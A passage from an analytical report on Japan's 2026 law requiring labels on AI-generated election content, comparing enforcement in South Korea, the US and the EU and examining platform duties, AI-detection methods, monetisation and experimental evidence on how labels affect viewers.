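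Japanese media have mostly criticised the lack of penalties for platforms, not for people who post unlabelled videos. Hürriyet Daily News reports that local media doubted the law would be effective, and cites a suggestion in the business daily Nikkei that the Japanese government wanted to avoid the kind of friction that European fines had caused between the US and the EU. That is a plausible reason for leniency towards American companies, but not towards voters who leave off a label. Concern for free expression and the difficulty of drafting a clear offence better explain why those voters aren't fined.

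J-CAST News summed up the law as "no penalties, left to the operators" in its interview with Kazunori Kawamura, *"A Framework for Cooperation Is Needed"* (2026). The law sets no fines, but the ministry isn't leaving everything to the companies. Its draft guidelines recommend measures such as warnings on AI images, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *Draft Guidelines on Election Disinformation* (2026).

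Kawamura, a professor at Takushoku University who sits on a ministry study group, thinks the law lacks a framework for election commissions, police and platforms to work together. Campaigns on social media attract interference from outside the constituency, which a city's election commission can hardly handle alone. In the mayoral example, the candidate has to approach X and the police separately, and neither has to share information with the other. If they worked together, a commission could confirm that a complaint came from the candidate and pass it on, and police could ask a platform to preserve the account's records before the owner deleted them.

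Kawamura also said that the authorities can't crack down on false information without first stating what counts as false. Without a definition, a platform may treat a video of one lawmaker as fake and allow a similar one of another, and Japanese companies may judge videos differently from Google or X. The law felt like a stopgap to Kawamura, who suspected that the parties had avoided these details because the debate would have taken too long and spread to the smear-video allegations against the prime minister.

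Such cooperation suits missing labels better than falsehoods, because a commission could ask a distributor how a video was made without ruling on whether its message was true. Critics could still object that involving the police would frighten people whose only mistake was omitting a label. Limiting the police to suspected crimes and leaving labels to the commission and the platform would answer much of this objection. Kawamura is a member of the Miyagi panel, so the proposal needn't conflict with the panel's preference for minimal intervention.

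It is less certain that platforms would respond in time. South Korea's election commission already asks them to delete unlawful posts, but 11,105 stayed online despite its requests. The Asia Business Daily's *Around 10,000 Illegal Online Election Posts Left in Plain Sight* reports these figures, which the commission gave to a lawmaker. The delays were worst on foreign services such as Facebook, Instagram and YouTube, which Japanese campaigns also use.

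## Whether similar rules are obeyed in other countries

Japan's labelling duty carries no penalty. South Korea, most American states and the European Union already have similar rules, and people break them even though many carry fines or prison terms. South Korean officials asked for the removal of more than ten thousand illegal AI posts in each of the country's last two nationwide elections, and about seven in ten AI-made political ads that researchers found in the United States did not disclose the use of AI. Neither figure directly measures how many people will add a label when there is no penalty for leaving it out.

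### South Korea: a ban, and before it a label

South Korea's rule depends on how close the vote is. During the 90 days before a vote, Article 82-8 of the Public Official Election Act forbids anyone to make, edit, share, show or post AI-made sounds, images or videos for campaigning if they are hard to distinguish from reality. The penalty is up to seven years in prison or a fine of 10 million to 50 million won, according to Kim's *Making a Deepvoice or Deepfake Image of a Would-Be Candidate* (2025). Before the 90 days begin, realistic AI material is legal if it is clearly labelled "AI-generated", according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Deepfakes, real votes* (2026). Because Article 82-8 includes sounds, it plainly covers a cloned voice over real footage, which the Japanese rule may not.

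South Korean lawmakers nearly chose a labelling rule like Japan's. In the 2022 presidential race, an AI avatar of Yoon Suk Yeol that answered questions online became popular with young voters. A few months later, some local candidates from Yoon's party used an avatar in fake videos in which he seemed to endorse them. The National Election Commission could do little because the law contained no penalty. When a parliamentary committee discussed the problem in November 2023, it first leaned towards allowing AI content with a label, but moved to a ban after one member, Jang Dong-hyeok, argued that fake videos were hard to define in law and that the potential for abuse was extensive.

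The table combines police figures from Choi (2026), *Police Investigate 8,192 People in First Sole Charge of Election Crime*, with the commission's counts. The commission's counts for 2024 and 2025 come from Ahn (2026), *Over 10,000 'AI·deepfake illegal election materials' proliferated during the presidential election*, and its 2026 count comes from The Asia Business Daily's *Surge in Election Campaign 'Deepfake Posts' Violations*.

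| Election | Illegal AI posts | Known further action |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament, April 2024 | 388 | One warning and two requests to comply, by the day before the vote |
| President, June 2025 | 10,510 | Police investigated 26 people and sent 3 to prosecutors |
| Local, June 2026 | 10,319 by 27 May | Police investigated 87 people and sent 26 to prosecutors |

These figures show how many posts broke a ban, so they don't measure how many lacked a label. Some of the posts may well have carried one, since a label doesn't make a realistic fake legal in the last 90 days. The commission also doesn't count people who gave up on an AI video because of the ban, so nobody can calculate a compliance rate. The figures do show that thousands of such posts appeared online despite the threat of seven years in prison.

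There is much less evidence about the labelling duty itself. MLex's *First enforcement of election law on AI deepfakes reported in South Korea* (2025) reports that the commission's branch in a small city in North Gyeongsang Province fined two people 5 million won each (about $3,400) in December 2025 for breaking the disclosure requirements. MLex calls this the first enforcement of the rules on deepfakes, but the OECD's *Korean Election Commission Takes Legal Action Over Deepfake Election Ads* (2025) records a criminal complaint from the previous May, so these were probably only the first fines for a missing label.

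### What South Korean officials do about the posts

For nearly all the posts, the commission only requested deletion. The Asia Business Daily's *Illegal Election Campaigns Rampant Online* reports that the commission had made 384 such requests by the day before the 2024 vote. By 20 May 2026 it had made 8,832 for that year's local elections. In cases it considered intentional or malicious, it had also issued 32 warnings, filed two criminal complaints and asked for one investigation, or about one such step for every 250 deletion requests.

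Police had separately caught 51 people in 32 deepfake cases by election day, according to The Asia Business Daily's *From Deepfakes to Assault*. Sixteen cases involved video, 15 images and one a voice. The total had reached 87 people when the six-month time limit for prosecution expired on 3 December, about one percent of the 8,192 people whom police investigated for all election crimes. Police sent 26 of the 87 to prosecutors, a larger share than in 2025, but these people still have to be charged and tried.

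Platforms delete most of what the commission reports. According to The Asia Business Daily, 11,105 of 251,379 illegal posts over four elections stayed online despite the commission's requests, so about 96 percent eventually came down. X left 10.3 percent online, Facebook and Instagram 9.5 percent, and YouTube 7 percent, the same newspaper reports. Judging by the commission's counts for 2024 and 2025, at most about 4 percent of the posts were AI fakes. The figures also don't show how many posts came down before the vote, which matters more to a candidate than the eventual total.

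Since December 2025 the commission has had a team of 440 people working on false information and defamation. Under the procedure it described in 2025, staff look at and listen to a suspicious post, run it through detection software and then consult an AI expert. A detection model that the interior ministry and the National Forensic Service built for the 2026 elections was about 92 percent accurate in tests. If it is equally accurate on genuine and fake videos, it would wrongly flag about 80 of every 1,000 genuine ones, which is a good reason not to rely on software alone. A commission official told Korea JoongAng Daily that officials have trouble identifying what people share in closed group chats on KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging app.

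The size of this effort makes it hard to tell how much the problem grew. Better and cheaper AI tools must explain some of the rise from 388 posts to more than 10,000, but a commission also finds more posts when it searches harder.

### The United States: advertisements in the 2026 midterms

No US federal law requires a label on AI-made political ads. By June 2026, more than 30 states had passed laws on AI-generated media that apply to political advertising, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). The most common kind requires a clear spoken or visible label on deepfakes. Colorado and Washington also require a tag in the file's metadata, and some states ban certain deepfakes.

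The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks election advertising, has the best figures on whether campaigns label the use of AI in their ads. In May 2026 it knew of 33 ads made or enhanced with AI, of which 48 percent disclosed this (*Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*). By 4 September it knew of 164, of which 69 percent had no disclosure (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). By 11 October it had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, and more than 70 percent did not disclose it (Fortune, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, 2026).

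If the September list includes all the ads from May, only about a quarter of those added after May had a label. Campaigns may have become less willing to label their ads as AI became more common, or the researchers may have become better at finding unlabelled ones.

The sample isn't random, because the researchers found ads by following news reports about AI ads, searching for AI disclaimers, and watching for AI visuals in the television and online ads they were already tracking. Searching for disclaimers turns up labelled ads more easily than unlabelled ones, so the true share of labelled ads is probably lower. Relying on news reports may have the opposite effect, since journalists are more likely to write about an ad that hides its use of AI. These methods miss most ads with only slight AI editing, but many of those would need no label under a rule like Japan's.

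Travis Ridout, one of the project's directors, compared the ads with a list of state laws. In states with a law on AI in campaign ads, 29 percent of the AI ads disclosed their use of AI, compared with 32 percent in states without one, according to Japan Today's *AI ads are popular in 2026 midterms* (2026). The two groups together had at most a couple of hundred ads, so the difference amounts to a handful of ads and could easily be chance. But if the laws had a large effect, it should have been visible.

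Ridout's comparison does not show how many ads broke a law. It would be wrong to say that 70 percent of these campaigns did, because many may have had no legal duty to label anything. Tennessee's law, for example, covers only deepfakes that impersonate candidates, so an ad there with an AI-made crowd would need no label. Other ads may have aired before their state passed its law.

The 32 percent labelling rate in states without a law is the best available evidence that some campaigns label voluntarily. The rate surprised Ridout, who thought the choice might depend on the consultant or firm producing the ad. The labelling isn't purely voluntary, however, because Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and most other social media platforms have their own disclosure rules for political ads. A campaign that labels a video to meet YouTube's rules may send the same file to a television station.

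### Complaints and court rulings in American states

Enforcement has been slow in places that have tried it. Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York, ran a 43-second ad in which AI versions of Governor Kathy Hochul and New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, walked through a park having a conversation that made both look bad. New York requires political communications to disclose such use of AI, but the ad did not include a disclosure. The state Democratic Party complained to the Board of Elections in August.

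In Oregon, officials investigated whether Jonathan Lockwood had broken a two-year-old disclosure law by posting a series of AI videos on social media while seeking the Republican nomination for a seat in Congress. He had already lost the primary by July, when Oregon's public broadcaster called the investigation a test case for the law (OPB, 2026).

Some of the laws have failed in court. In August 2025, a federal judge in *Kohls v. Bonta* struck down a 2024 California law against deceptive AI content about elections, on free speech grounds. Christopher Kohls had sued after making a parody campaign ad that imitated Kamala Harris's voice. The law allowed labelled satire, but the label had to be at least as large as the biggest text in the video. The judge had already blocked most of the law in 2024, noting that such a label could fill the whole screen. The judge also struck down a companion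 law that required large platforms to remove or label such content, because it conflicted with the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what users post.

Article 142-5 is much less open to the first objection, since a short caption is enough.

### The European Union: too early to tell

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required people and companies to disclose deepfakes they make with AI, unless they use it in a purely personal capacity. The duty covers images, video and sound that falsely appear real, and breaking it can cost up to €15 million or, for a company, 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. Japan Today's *Made by AI?* (2026) mentions exemptions for "artistic, creative, satirical, fictional" work, but for deepfakes the Act's text only relaxes the duty. A satirist must still disclose the use of AI, but may do so in a way that doesn't spoil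 the work. The Japanese law has no such provision for satire.

There is no useful evidence on compliance yet. AI systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to adapt to the new rules. TikTok says more than three billion items on its service carry AI labels, but this includes labels from its own detection technology. We also can't calculate a rate without knowing how many AI items have no label. Companies have also complained about the rules. Karen Massin of Google warned that overlapping labels and legal notices could make it harder for people to get the context they need.

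### Carelessness and deception

An unlabelled AI video may come from a supporter who has never heard of the rule or from somebody trying to fool voters. In South Korea, unaware supporters seem far more common, since the commission treated so few cases as intentional or malicious. Korean officials say people often ask them why they interfere with posts "simply made out of fan support". But it is hard to prove what the person behind an anonymous account intended, so the real number of deceivers is probably higher than the commission's count.

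In May 2026, a picture spread online of a man in a Rebuilding Korea Party jacket, seen from behind, carrying shopping bags through a market. He looked like Cho Kuk, the party's candidate in a parliamentary by-election, but the picture was AI-generated, and Cho's campaign denied any involvement. It had thousands of views before people learned that AI had made it. An admirer could have made it without meaning to deceive anyone, but it still misled viewers.

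Other cases are harder to excuse. In February 2026 Park Seong-jin, who was running for mayor of a district in Ulsan, posted a fake news report in which an AI-made presenter announced that TIME magazine had chosen Park to lead the district. The 90-day ban did not begin until 5 March, so a label would have satisfied the deepfake rule, but the report would still have been false. The commission filed a criminal complaint, and Park withdrew two weeks later. In the race for governor of South Gyeongsang Province, police investigated allegations that a candidate's campaign had produced deepfakes to defame an opponent, according to the OECD's *AI Deepfake Videos Used for Election Misinformation in South Korea's Gyeongnam Governor Race* (2026).

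American campaigns often fall somewhere in between. Blakeman's ad displayed a line throughout naming who had paid for it, so the campaign clearly knew how to put a legal notice on a video. It may have left off an AI label because it didn't know about the new law, or because it thought a label would weaken the ad. In January 2026, the Texas senator John Cornyn posted a fake video that showed a rival, Wesley Hunt, as a "show dog", and The Texas Tribune (2026) found that it had no disclosure either. Few viewers are likely to have taken the video literally, so the missing label did not necessarily deceive anyone. A parody channel that showed Donald Trump as a baby did have a notice on YouTube that the content was altered or synthetic.

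Reminders could work well on people who don't know the rule, even without a penalty.

### What carries over to Japan

South Korea is the country most like Japan in who posts AI election content. Its ban, like Japan's labelling duty, applies to ordinary voters as well as candidates. Only candidates and parties there may buy online campaign ads, according to the election commission's casebook for the 2026 local elections, and Japan has similar restrictions. AI election content in both countries therefore comes largely from unpaid posts, many by people outside any campaign's control. The EU rule doesn't cover most such people, so even good compliance in Europe would be little evidence of whether they obey such rules.

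The American figures cover paid ads, which make up very little of a Japanese campaign, but they are still relevant to Japanese parties and established candidates. The sponsors of American ads are mostly organisations with money, professional advisers and names that the public can look up. If most of them leave the label off, it is hard to be confident that Japanese campaigns will always add it. Japan does have one advantage, since a single national rule is easier to learn than the laws of more than 30 states.

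Timing is less favourable to Japan, where a city campaign lasts a week. South Koreans may campaign online at any time except where a specific ban applies, and the commission can look for illegal fakes throughout the 90 days before a vote. Even with that much time, it made 1,487 new deletion requests between 20 and 27 May 2026, more than 200 a day.

The largest difference is that South Korea employs people to look for violations, while Japan's 2026 law doesn't set up a comparable team. A city's election commission is also busy with other work in the week before a vote. In April 2027, rival candidates and reporters will probably be the first to notice most missing labels, as the Democrats were in New York. Rivals and reporters have good reason to check the official account of a candidate for governor, but much less reason to check a supporter's posts about a town council race.

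## What the large platforms must do

Social media companies can search their services on the scale that South Korea's election commission does, but no Japanese election commission can. The 2026 law gives the largest of these companies a duty in the new Article 27-2 of the Information Distribution Platform Act. The duty is broad, and the companies can largely choose how to meet it. They risk a penalty only if they fail to report on what they did.

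### The duty to reduce harm

Article 27-2 requires large platforms to take whatever measures are necessary to reduce the harm from information likely to damage the fairness of elections. According to the ministry's comparison of the old and new provisions, the article gives three examples of such information: information that breaks the law, false information, and information that distorts facts. The measures must suit the service. For example, a video site that pays its uploaders can change the payments, but a bulletin board that pays nobody must use a different measure. The minister must issue guidelines on these measures and publish them promptly.

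The Act's older duties mostly apply when somebody complains about a post or when the platform removes one. Article 27-2 applies even if nobody has complained and the information wrongs no one in particular. It could therefore cover an AI-generated image or video of a crowd cheering for a candidate.

A week before the bill was enacted, at the twelfth meeting of the ministry's *Study Group on Issues in Online Information Distribution* (2026), the legal scholar Masahiro Sogabe called it a first step towards a "due diligence" duty like the one in the EU's Digital Services Act. That act requires services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks they create. Another legal scholar in the group, Naoto Ikegai, thought the earlier Japanese rules had gone about 0.2 of a step in this direction. Japan's new duty is still much narrower than the European one. It covers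 only elections, and platforms must evaluate their own work afterwards but don't have to assess the risks beforehand.

### Thirteen operators

The internal affairs minister decides which operators count as large. A service qualifies if it averages more than ten million different people posting in a month, or more than two million posts, and its operator is technically able to remove posts. The minister can't designate kinds of service that are unlikely to cause harm. Until now, the minister also had to find a particular need for faster and more transparent removals. Under the 2026 law, a need for the Act's other measures can also justify designation, so a service with few defamation complaints but many misleading election videos should be easier to designate.

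The minister designated nine operators in April and May 2025. INTERNET Watch's *Ministry Adds pixiv, note and Others to Large Platforms* (2026) reports that four more were designated on 31 August 2026. The table combines the ministry's 31 August notice with the services listed in Wakasugi's blog post *Company Reports on the Information Distribution Platform Act* (2026).

| Operator | Services | Designated |
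|---|---|---|
| Google | YouTube | April 2025 |
| LY Corporation | Yahoo! Chiebukuro, Yahoo! Finance, LINE OpenChat, LINE VOOM | April 2025 |
| Meta | Facebook, Instagram, Threads | April 2025 |
| TikTok | TikTok, TikTok Lite | April 2025 |
| X | X | April 2025 |
| Dwango | Most of Niconico | May 2025 |
| CyberAgent | Ameba Blog | May 2025 |
| Shonan Seibu Home | Bakusai.com | May 2025 |
| Pinterest | Pinterest | May 2025 |
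| JSquared | Girls Channel | August 2026 |
| pixiv | pixiv | August 2026 |
| note | note | August 2026 |
| A private individual | Sukikirai.com | August 2026 |

The list covers the services where the best-known fakes of early 2026 spread. It includes LINE's open chat rooms and video feed but not ordinary LINE chats, because the Act deals with communication open to the public. A supporter who sends a fake to a family group on LINE still has to label it if it is election material, but LINE has no duty under Article 27-2 to act on it. The list doesn't cover AI video generators either.

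The same article applies to Google and to the one person who runs Sukikirai.com, a site where people vote on whether they like or dislike celebrities. Its wording about the nature of the service presumably lets that person do much less.

### Doing too little and reporting too little

A large platform that did nothing about AI fakes in April 2027 would break Article 27-2, but the minister couldn't order it to do more or fine it. According to Furuta, Ichiro Aisawa, one of the bill's sponsors, told parliament that operators would decide which measures to take and that these would not be subject to administrative orders or penalties. Aisawa said this was to respect freedom of expression as much as possible.

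The duty to report is much firmer. Article 28 already required large platforms to publish a yearly account and self-assessment of how they handle removal requests. The 2026 law requires both to cover the mitigation measures too. If a platform leaves them out, the minister can recommend a correction, and can order one if the platform refuses without good reason. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's summary of the draft guidelines, breaking the order carries up to one year's imprisonment or a fine of up to one million yen for the person responsible, and a fine of up to 100 million yen for the company. The minister can also demand information to enforce the reporting duty, and a platform that ignores the demand or lies risks a fine of up to 500,000 yen.

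A platform that honestly reports doing very little is therefore safer than one that did a great deal but refused to report it. This odd result makes some sense, because the government can require facts without deciding which posts a company should act against, and voters, advertisers and reporters can criticise a company that admits to doing nothing. This public pressure works only if the reports are informative and come out while people still care.

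There are reasons to doubt both. The first yearly reports under the older rules came out by June 2026. Wakasugi, a software engineer, found the nine reports in nine different places and couldn't tell whether Pinterest's page was meant to meet the Japanese law. Ministry slides from July 2026 list recommendations to some operators among the steps for enforcing the Act's existing duties, so the ministry is at least willing to use its powers. But the ministry also monitors companies' voluntary efforts against investment scams that impersonate celebrities, and there four large platforms disclosed too little about what they had removed. Nihon Jiji Shimbun reports that Hisayuki Fujii, the internal affairs minister, responded on 17 November that the ministry would keep encouraging them to improve voluntarily.

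The large platforms may not report on what they did in the April 2027 unified local elections until spring 2028. TikTok's first report covers the 2025 fiscal year, which ended in March 2026. If the companies keep to that timetable, the reports due in spring 2027 will cover only the first month of the new duty, and the elections will fall into the following year's reports.

### The draft guidelines of October 2026

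The ministry published its draft guidelines on 23 October 2026, along with a draft ordinance on the yearly report, and accepted comments from 24 October to 24 November. It plans to finalise the text after considering the comments, and both documents take effect with the law on 1 March 2027. The draft guidelines give examples of recommended measures in nine areas, which Nihon Jiji Shimbun lists.

| Area | Recommended examples |
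|---|---|
| Staff | Add people around elections, including legal experts |
| Removal | Delete posts or suspend accounts under the platform's own terms, after complaints or its own detection |
| Payments | Vet accounts strictly, show which ones earn money, revise payments linked to views, suspend payments |
| AI content | Set rules, give users a labelling tool, detect AI content and warn viewers |
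| Who is posting | Show that an account's identity has been verified, and its country or region |
| Ranking | Promote official information, demote falsehoods, add warnings based on fact-checks |
| Artificial spread | Detect mass posting by programs or banks of devices, and act on the accounts |
| Cooperation | Share information with election bodies and fact-checkers, open a desk for candidates and parties |
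| Analysis | Study the situation with academics and research organisations |

None of these measures is compulsory. The draft repeatedly describes them as examples and leaves the choice to the platform. It is firmer about restraint, stating that removing posts when something milder would do is "not appropriate" and asking platforms not to treat particular users or opinions differently without a good reason. It calls it "desirable" for platforms to publish their criteria in advance and to tell people whose posts are affected what they did and why. The draft only "expects" services outside the list of large platforms to take similar steps.

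The part on AI content assumes that distributors have their own duty to label, and recommends a tool to make labelling easy. It also suggests that platforms themselves detect AI content likely to harm the fairness of an election, such as false information about a candidate, and warn viewers even if the person posting it has not labelled it. This turns much of the parties' 14 May plan into advice, and should matter most for anonymous accounts.

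The ministry deliberately gives no examples of harmful posts because it worried that people would assume anything not listed was acceptable, or that companies would treat the examples as a request to remove posts and take down too much. Following the debate in parliament, the draft does state that malicious abuse of a candidate can count as harmful if it uses false or distorted facts. A list of forbidden claims written by a minister would be much more worrying than this lack of detail, though companies will want more guidance. Under the draft, later revisions will follow what the cross-party council agrees, which puts in writing part of what the bill's sponsor promised the Communist Party.

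### How a platform can tell that AI made a clip

A platform can put a warning on an unlabelled clip only if it knows, or can guess, where the clip came from. It can learn this from the uploader, data attached to the file, a hidden watermark in the picture, or software that checks the picture for signs of AI.

The simplest method is the uploader's declaration. The upload page asks whether AI made or altered anything realistic, and if the uploader says yes, the post gets a visible tag. This costs almost nothing and can cover cases that software can't detect, such as a genuine video in which AI replaced one sign in the background. But like Article 142-5, it depends on people being honest. Uploaders also need to know how a clip was made, and somebody who downloaded it from another service may not.

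Provenance data is a record attached to a file. Under the most widely used standard, called Content Credentials, an AI tool attaches a note that it made the picture, and editing programs can add what they changed. Each program signs its entry cryptographically. The signature depends on the exact contents, so a platform can detect later changes to the picture or the note. A valid signature from a company's tool is hard to forge, which makes a positive result quite reliable. But the record is easy to remove. A screenshot doesn't copy it, and many apps discard it when they compress a video. Plenty of cameras and AI tools never attach a record, so a platform can infer almost nothing from its absence. Article 142-5 doesn't require provenance data, whereas Utah's law on election content requires both provenance data and particular wording, according to a headline in Nihon Jiji Shimbun.

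An AI tool adds an invisible watermark by changing the pixels very slightly as it generates an image, in a pattern that people can't see but a matching detector can find. Because the pattern is spread over the whole picture, it often survives compression, cropping and screenshots, all of which can destroy provenance data. Heavy editing or a deliberate attack can still weaken it until the detector misses it. A larger gap is that a detector finds only the watermarks it was built for, so it misses images made by someone who downloads an open AI model, runs it on their own computer and leaves the watermark out.

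Because a watermark doesn't show how much the tool changed, as in the case of Reingold's photograph, it can also cast doubt on genuine footage. For example, a candidate might insult voters in front of a phone camera, and a supporter might use an AI editor to brighten the footage slightly before posting it. A platform that warns viewers about every watermarked video would then tell them that AI was involved, and the candidate could call the accurate recording a fake.

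Detection software works without help from the uploader or the AI company. Developers train it on large numbers of real and AI-made pictures until it can tell them apart by small irregularities in texture, lighting or movement. It tends to be less accurate on output from generators that weren't covered in its training and on blurry, compressed copies, which are what people usually share.

A detector's errors matter more than its accuracy figure suggests, because most videos are genuine. Suppose South Korea's detector, which is 92 percent accurate, checks 10,000 election videos, of which 100 are AI fakes. It catches 92 of the fakes but also flags 792 genuine videos, so only about one flagged video in ten is fake. The platform can demand stronger evidence before it shows a warning, but then it will miss more fakes. A sensible compromise is to let software choose which videos a person reviews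 first, and to reserve automatic warnings for videos with a valid signature or watermark. The platform would then need reviewers who understand Japanese and local politics, in a week when hundreds of cities may be voting.

If someone makes a fake rally video with a popular AI tool, the first platform to receive the original file can easily identify it from its signed record and watermark. A supporter might then film the screen with a phone, add music and upload the new file to another platform without ticking the disclosure box. The new file has no signed record, and its watermark may be too faint to read, so the second platform has to rely on running detection software on a poor copy.

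### How often platforms label what they could

In October 2025 The Washington Post tested eight large platforms by uploading a video made with OpenAI's Sora, with its Content Credentials intact. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and they had to open the description to find out. One video isn't enough to estimate how often any platform labels AI content, but this was an easy case because the credentials recorded where the video came from.

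The newsletter Indicator ran a larger test the same month, posting just over 500 AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled about 30 percent. All of them except LinkedIn are large platforms under the Japanese Act. The sample was big enough to show that the failures were not isolated, but Japanese campaigners may use different AI tools from the ones Indicator chose.

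Both tests are more than a year old, and labelling may well have improved since, as the EU's labelling rules have given AI companies a strong reason to mark their output. But the tests suggest that the main weakness in 2025 was platforms missing content from well-known tools whose makers had tried to make it identifiable, rather than skilled forgery. Companies can fix this if they want to. The yearly reports could help if they gave the share of known AI uploads that received a label, not just a total.

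### Why payments matter

Many services pay accounts by how many views their videos get. A person who earns money this way has no reason to care who wins, and can make flattering fakes of both a candidate and their rival.

Cheap AI makes posting clips for money more attractive. Suppose a platform pays 0.2 yen per view. A clip that costs 20,000 yen in actors and editing needs 100,000 views to break even, while an AI clip that costs 200 yen needs only 1,000. The maker of AI clips can afford to post dozens, let most of them fail, and copy whichever one makes people angry.

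Between the official announcement of the 2026 Okinawa governor's race and the close of voting, people uploaded 7,819 videos about it to YouTube, which drew about 183 million views in total. The official accounts of the two main candidates, Denny Tamaki and Genta Koja, received around 1.5 percent of those views. Furuta reports that six regional newspapers and Yuya Shibuya of the University of Tokyo examined the hundred most-watched videos and found 60 that were negative about Tamaki, none positive about him and none negative about Koja. The figures don't show how many videos earned money or used AI, and committed opponents could equally have produced such a lopsided set. But they do show how large the market for election videos by people other than the candidates has become.

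Suspending payments is still useful after the vote, when labels and removals do little good. Platforms usually pay some weeks after the views, so they can hold the money back while they check the video properly, and cancel the payment even if they were too slow to warn anyone. Once makers expect this, they have less reason to produce another fake.

Withholding payment won't stop everyone. Someone who wants a candidate to lose will post without being paid, and a creator hired by a campaign doesn't depend on the platform's money. An account can also use election clips to gain followers and earn money from them later. The draft's suggestion that platforms revise payments linked to views would do more to address the financial incentive, but it could reduce the companies' own income, so it is probably the recommendation they will be slowest to adopt.

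The other difficulty is deciding whose payments to stop. A platform could suspend them for all election videos during a campaign, which would be simple and neutral between candidates. But independent journalists who depend on that income would lose it in the weeks when their work is most useful. If the platform suspended payments only for misleading videos, these journalists would keep their income, but the platform would have to judge what is misleading. A reasonable middle course would be to withhold payments for videos that spread unusually fast and release the money after a check.

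Furuta expects that stopping payments would reduce posts made for money, but asks how anyone will know by how much. A platform can count the accounts it stopped paying, but outsiders need data to judge whether election information improved as a result. In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers used to follow what spread on its services. TikTok told the ministry's study group in October 2026 that its research tools were available in the United States, Europe and Brazil but not yet in Japan. X pointed to the public data from its Community Notes and to paid access. The EU gives vetted researchers a legal right to data, yet it still had to fine X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing such access. Japan's law contains no such right, so the companies will mostly be assessing their own results.

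### The companies' position and the risk to lawful speech

The industry's *Handbook on the Special Rule for Candidates* (2025) explains that a post's author may sue a platform for damages if it removes the post, and the person who complained may sue if it doesn't. The Act's special protection for removing election posts covers only part of this risk. Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *Five Large Platforms Differ on Removing Defamation* (2026) reports that Google, LY Corporation, Meta, TikTok and X gave the ministry's study group noticeably different answers in October 2026 about how they handle defamatory posts, and that X referred to the judgment of the courts. Waiting for a court to rule is a defensible way to protect speech, but few courts will do so during a seven-day campaign.

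Critics of strong duties fear that a company will delete whatever looks doubtful if it faces a penalty for leaving a harmful post up and none for deleting a harmless one. The deleted posts would include satire and true accusations that a candidate calls false. Ministry officials made this argument to the study group in July against requiring platforms to monitor everything, which they thought would also bring the state close to imposing censorship. Article 27-2 largely avoids this danger because it has no penalty for inaction and the draft guidelines contain no request to delete any particular post, but this also means that a company may do almost nothing.

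If a platform removes a post, Article 27 of the Act generally requires it to tell the author and give a reason. That duty doesn't apply when a platform mistakenly puts an AI warning on genuine footage, and the draft only calls an explanation desirable. During an election, putting a warning on a real recording could do about as much harm as leaving one off a fake. Platforms would do well to offer a quick appeal and to accept the original file as evidence.

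Companies also have a legal reason not to search too thoroughly for fakes. Under Article 3 of the Act, a platform is not liable to the victim of a post unless it knew that the post was there. Yamamoto, a member of the study group, asked whether a company "knows" about a post that only its AI system has detected. A ministry official replied that a user's report would very probably count as knowledge, but declined to give a general answer about automatic detection. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a platform not to scan for fakes of candidates, because each one it finds and leaves up could be used against it. The guidelines recommend such scanning, so it would help if the ministry or parliament settled whether automatic detection counts as knowledge.

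Asking people before they post avoids most of these problems. The study group discussed software that warns people if a draft post may violate somebody's rights, and one recorded comment was that this wouldn't restrict expression. The same approach would suit AI labels. If someone uploads a realistic clip with a candidate's name in the caption during a campaign, the platform could ask whether AI made it and offer to add the label. The person could still lie, but a supporter who had never heard of Article 142-5 would learn about it before posting.

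## What labels do to viewers' beliefs

A reminder before posting may persuade more people to add a label, but voters benefit only if the label changes how they treat the picture. The argument for labels therefore makes four assumptions about viewers:

1. They notice the label.
2. They understand what it means.
3. They then give the picture less weight.
4. They don't trust unlabelled pictures more as a result.

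Experiments suggest labels reduce belief in fakes, though usually not by much. They also reduce belief in true content, and they can make unlabelled content look slightly more trustworthy. Nearly all of this evidence comes from the United States and Europe.

### Whether viewers notice the label

Researchers often make their warnings hard to miss. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) kept a warning on the screen for at least five seconds before the video began. They point out that warnings in real life are often subtle and may go unnoticed.

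In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) put a small banner below the picture, which is closer to the caption a Japanese campaign might add. Some of their American respondents said they had missed it at first, although they had only one post to look at.

People may also forget where an image came from. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) gave 2,870 adults in the UK the same news article with either an agency photograph or a similar AI image, which was labelled for some participants. Afterwards, participants poorly remembered the picture's source. Either they never took in the information or they soon forgot it. Either would be a problem in an election, since people may see a clip days before they vote.

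A short caption in a crowded feed would satisfy Article 142-5, but it will probably have less effect than most of the labels in these experiments.

### What people take "AI-generated" to mean

An AI-generated picture can be accurate, but viewers don't distinguish very well between where a picture came from and whether it is true. Wittenberg and colleagues asked people how much each label had helped them judge whether the content was true. On average, they said that even the plain "AI-Generated" label had helped at least somewhat. Distrusting the labelled pictures was justified in that experiment because every picture was misleading, but the same habit leads to mistakes when some labelled posts are true.

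*Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a paper on platform labelling under EU law, cites earlier studies that found confusion over the meaning of AI labels. Research summarised in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) found that a label's wording, placement and appearance all change what people take it to mean. Japanese voters may see an unusually wide variety of labels because the law lets each distributor choose the words.

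More detailed labels don't seem to change behaviour. *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025) compared three levels of detail with 105 participants. The participants found the more detailed labels more transparent, but the extra detail didn't change how much they engaged with the images.

### How far belief falls

Wittenberg and colleagues ran two experiments in late 2023 with 7,579 Americans in total. Each person saw one social media post containing a misleading AI image that had circulated online. In the first experiment, the "AI-Generated" label reduced belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average person who saw this label was more sceptical than about 56 percent of those who saw none, compared with 50 percent if the label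 had no effect.

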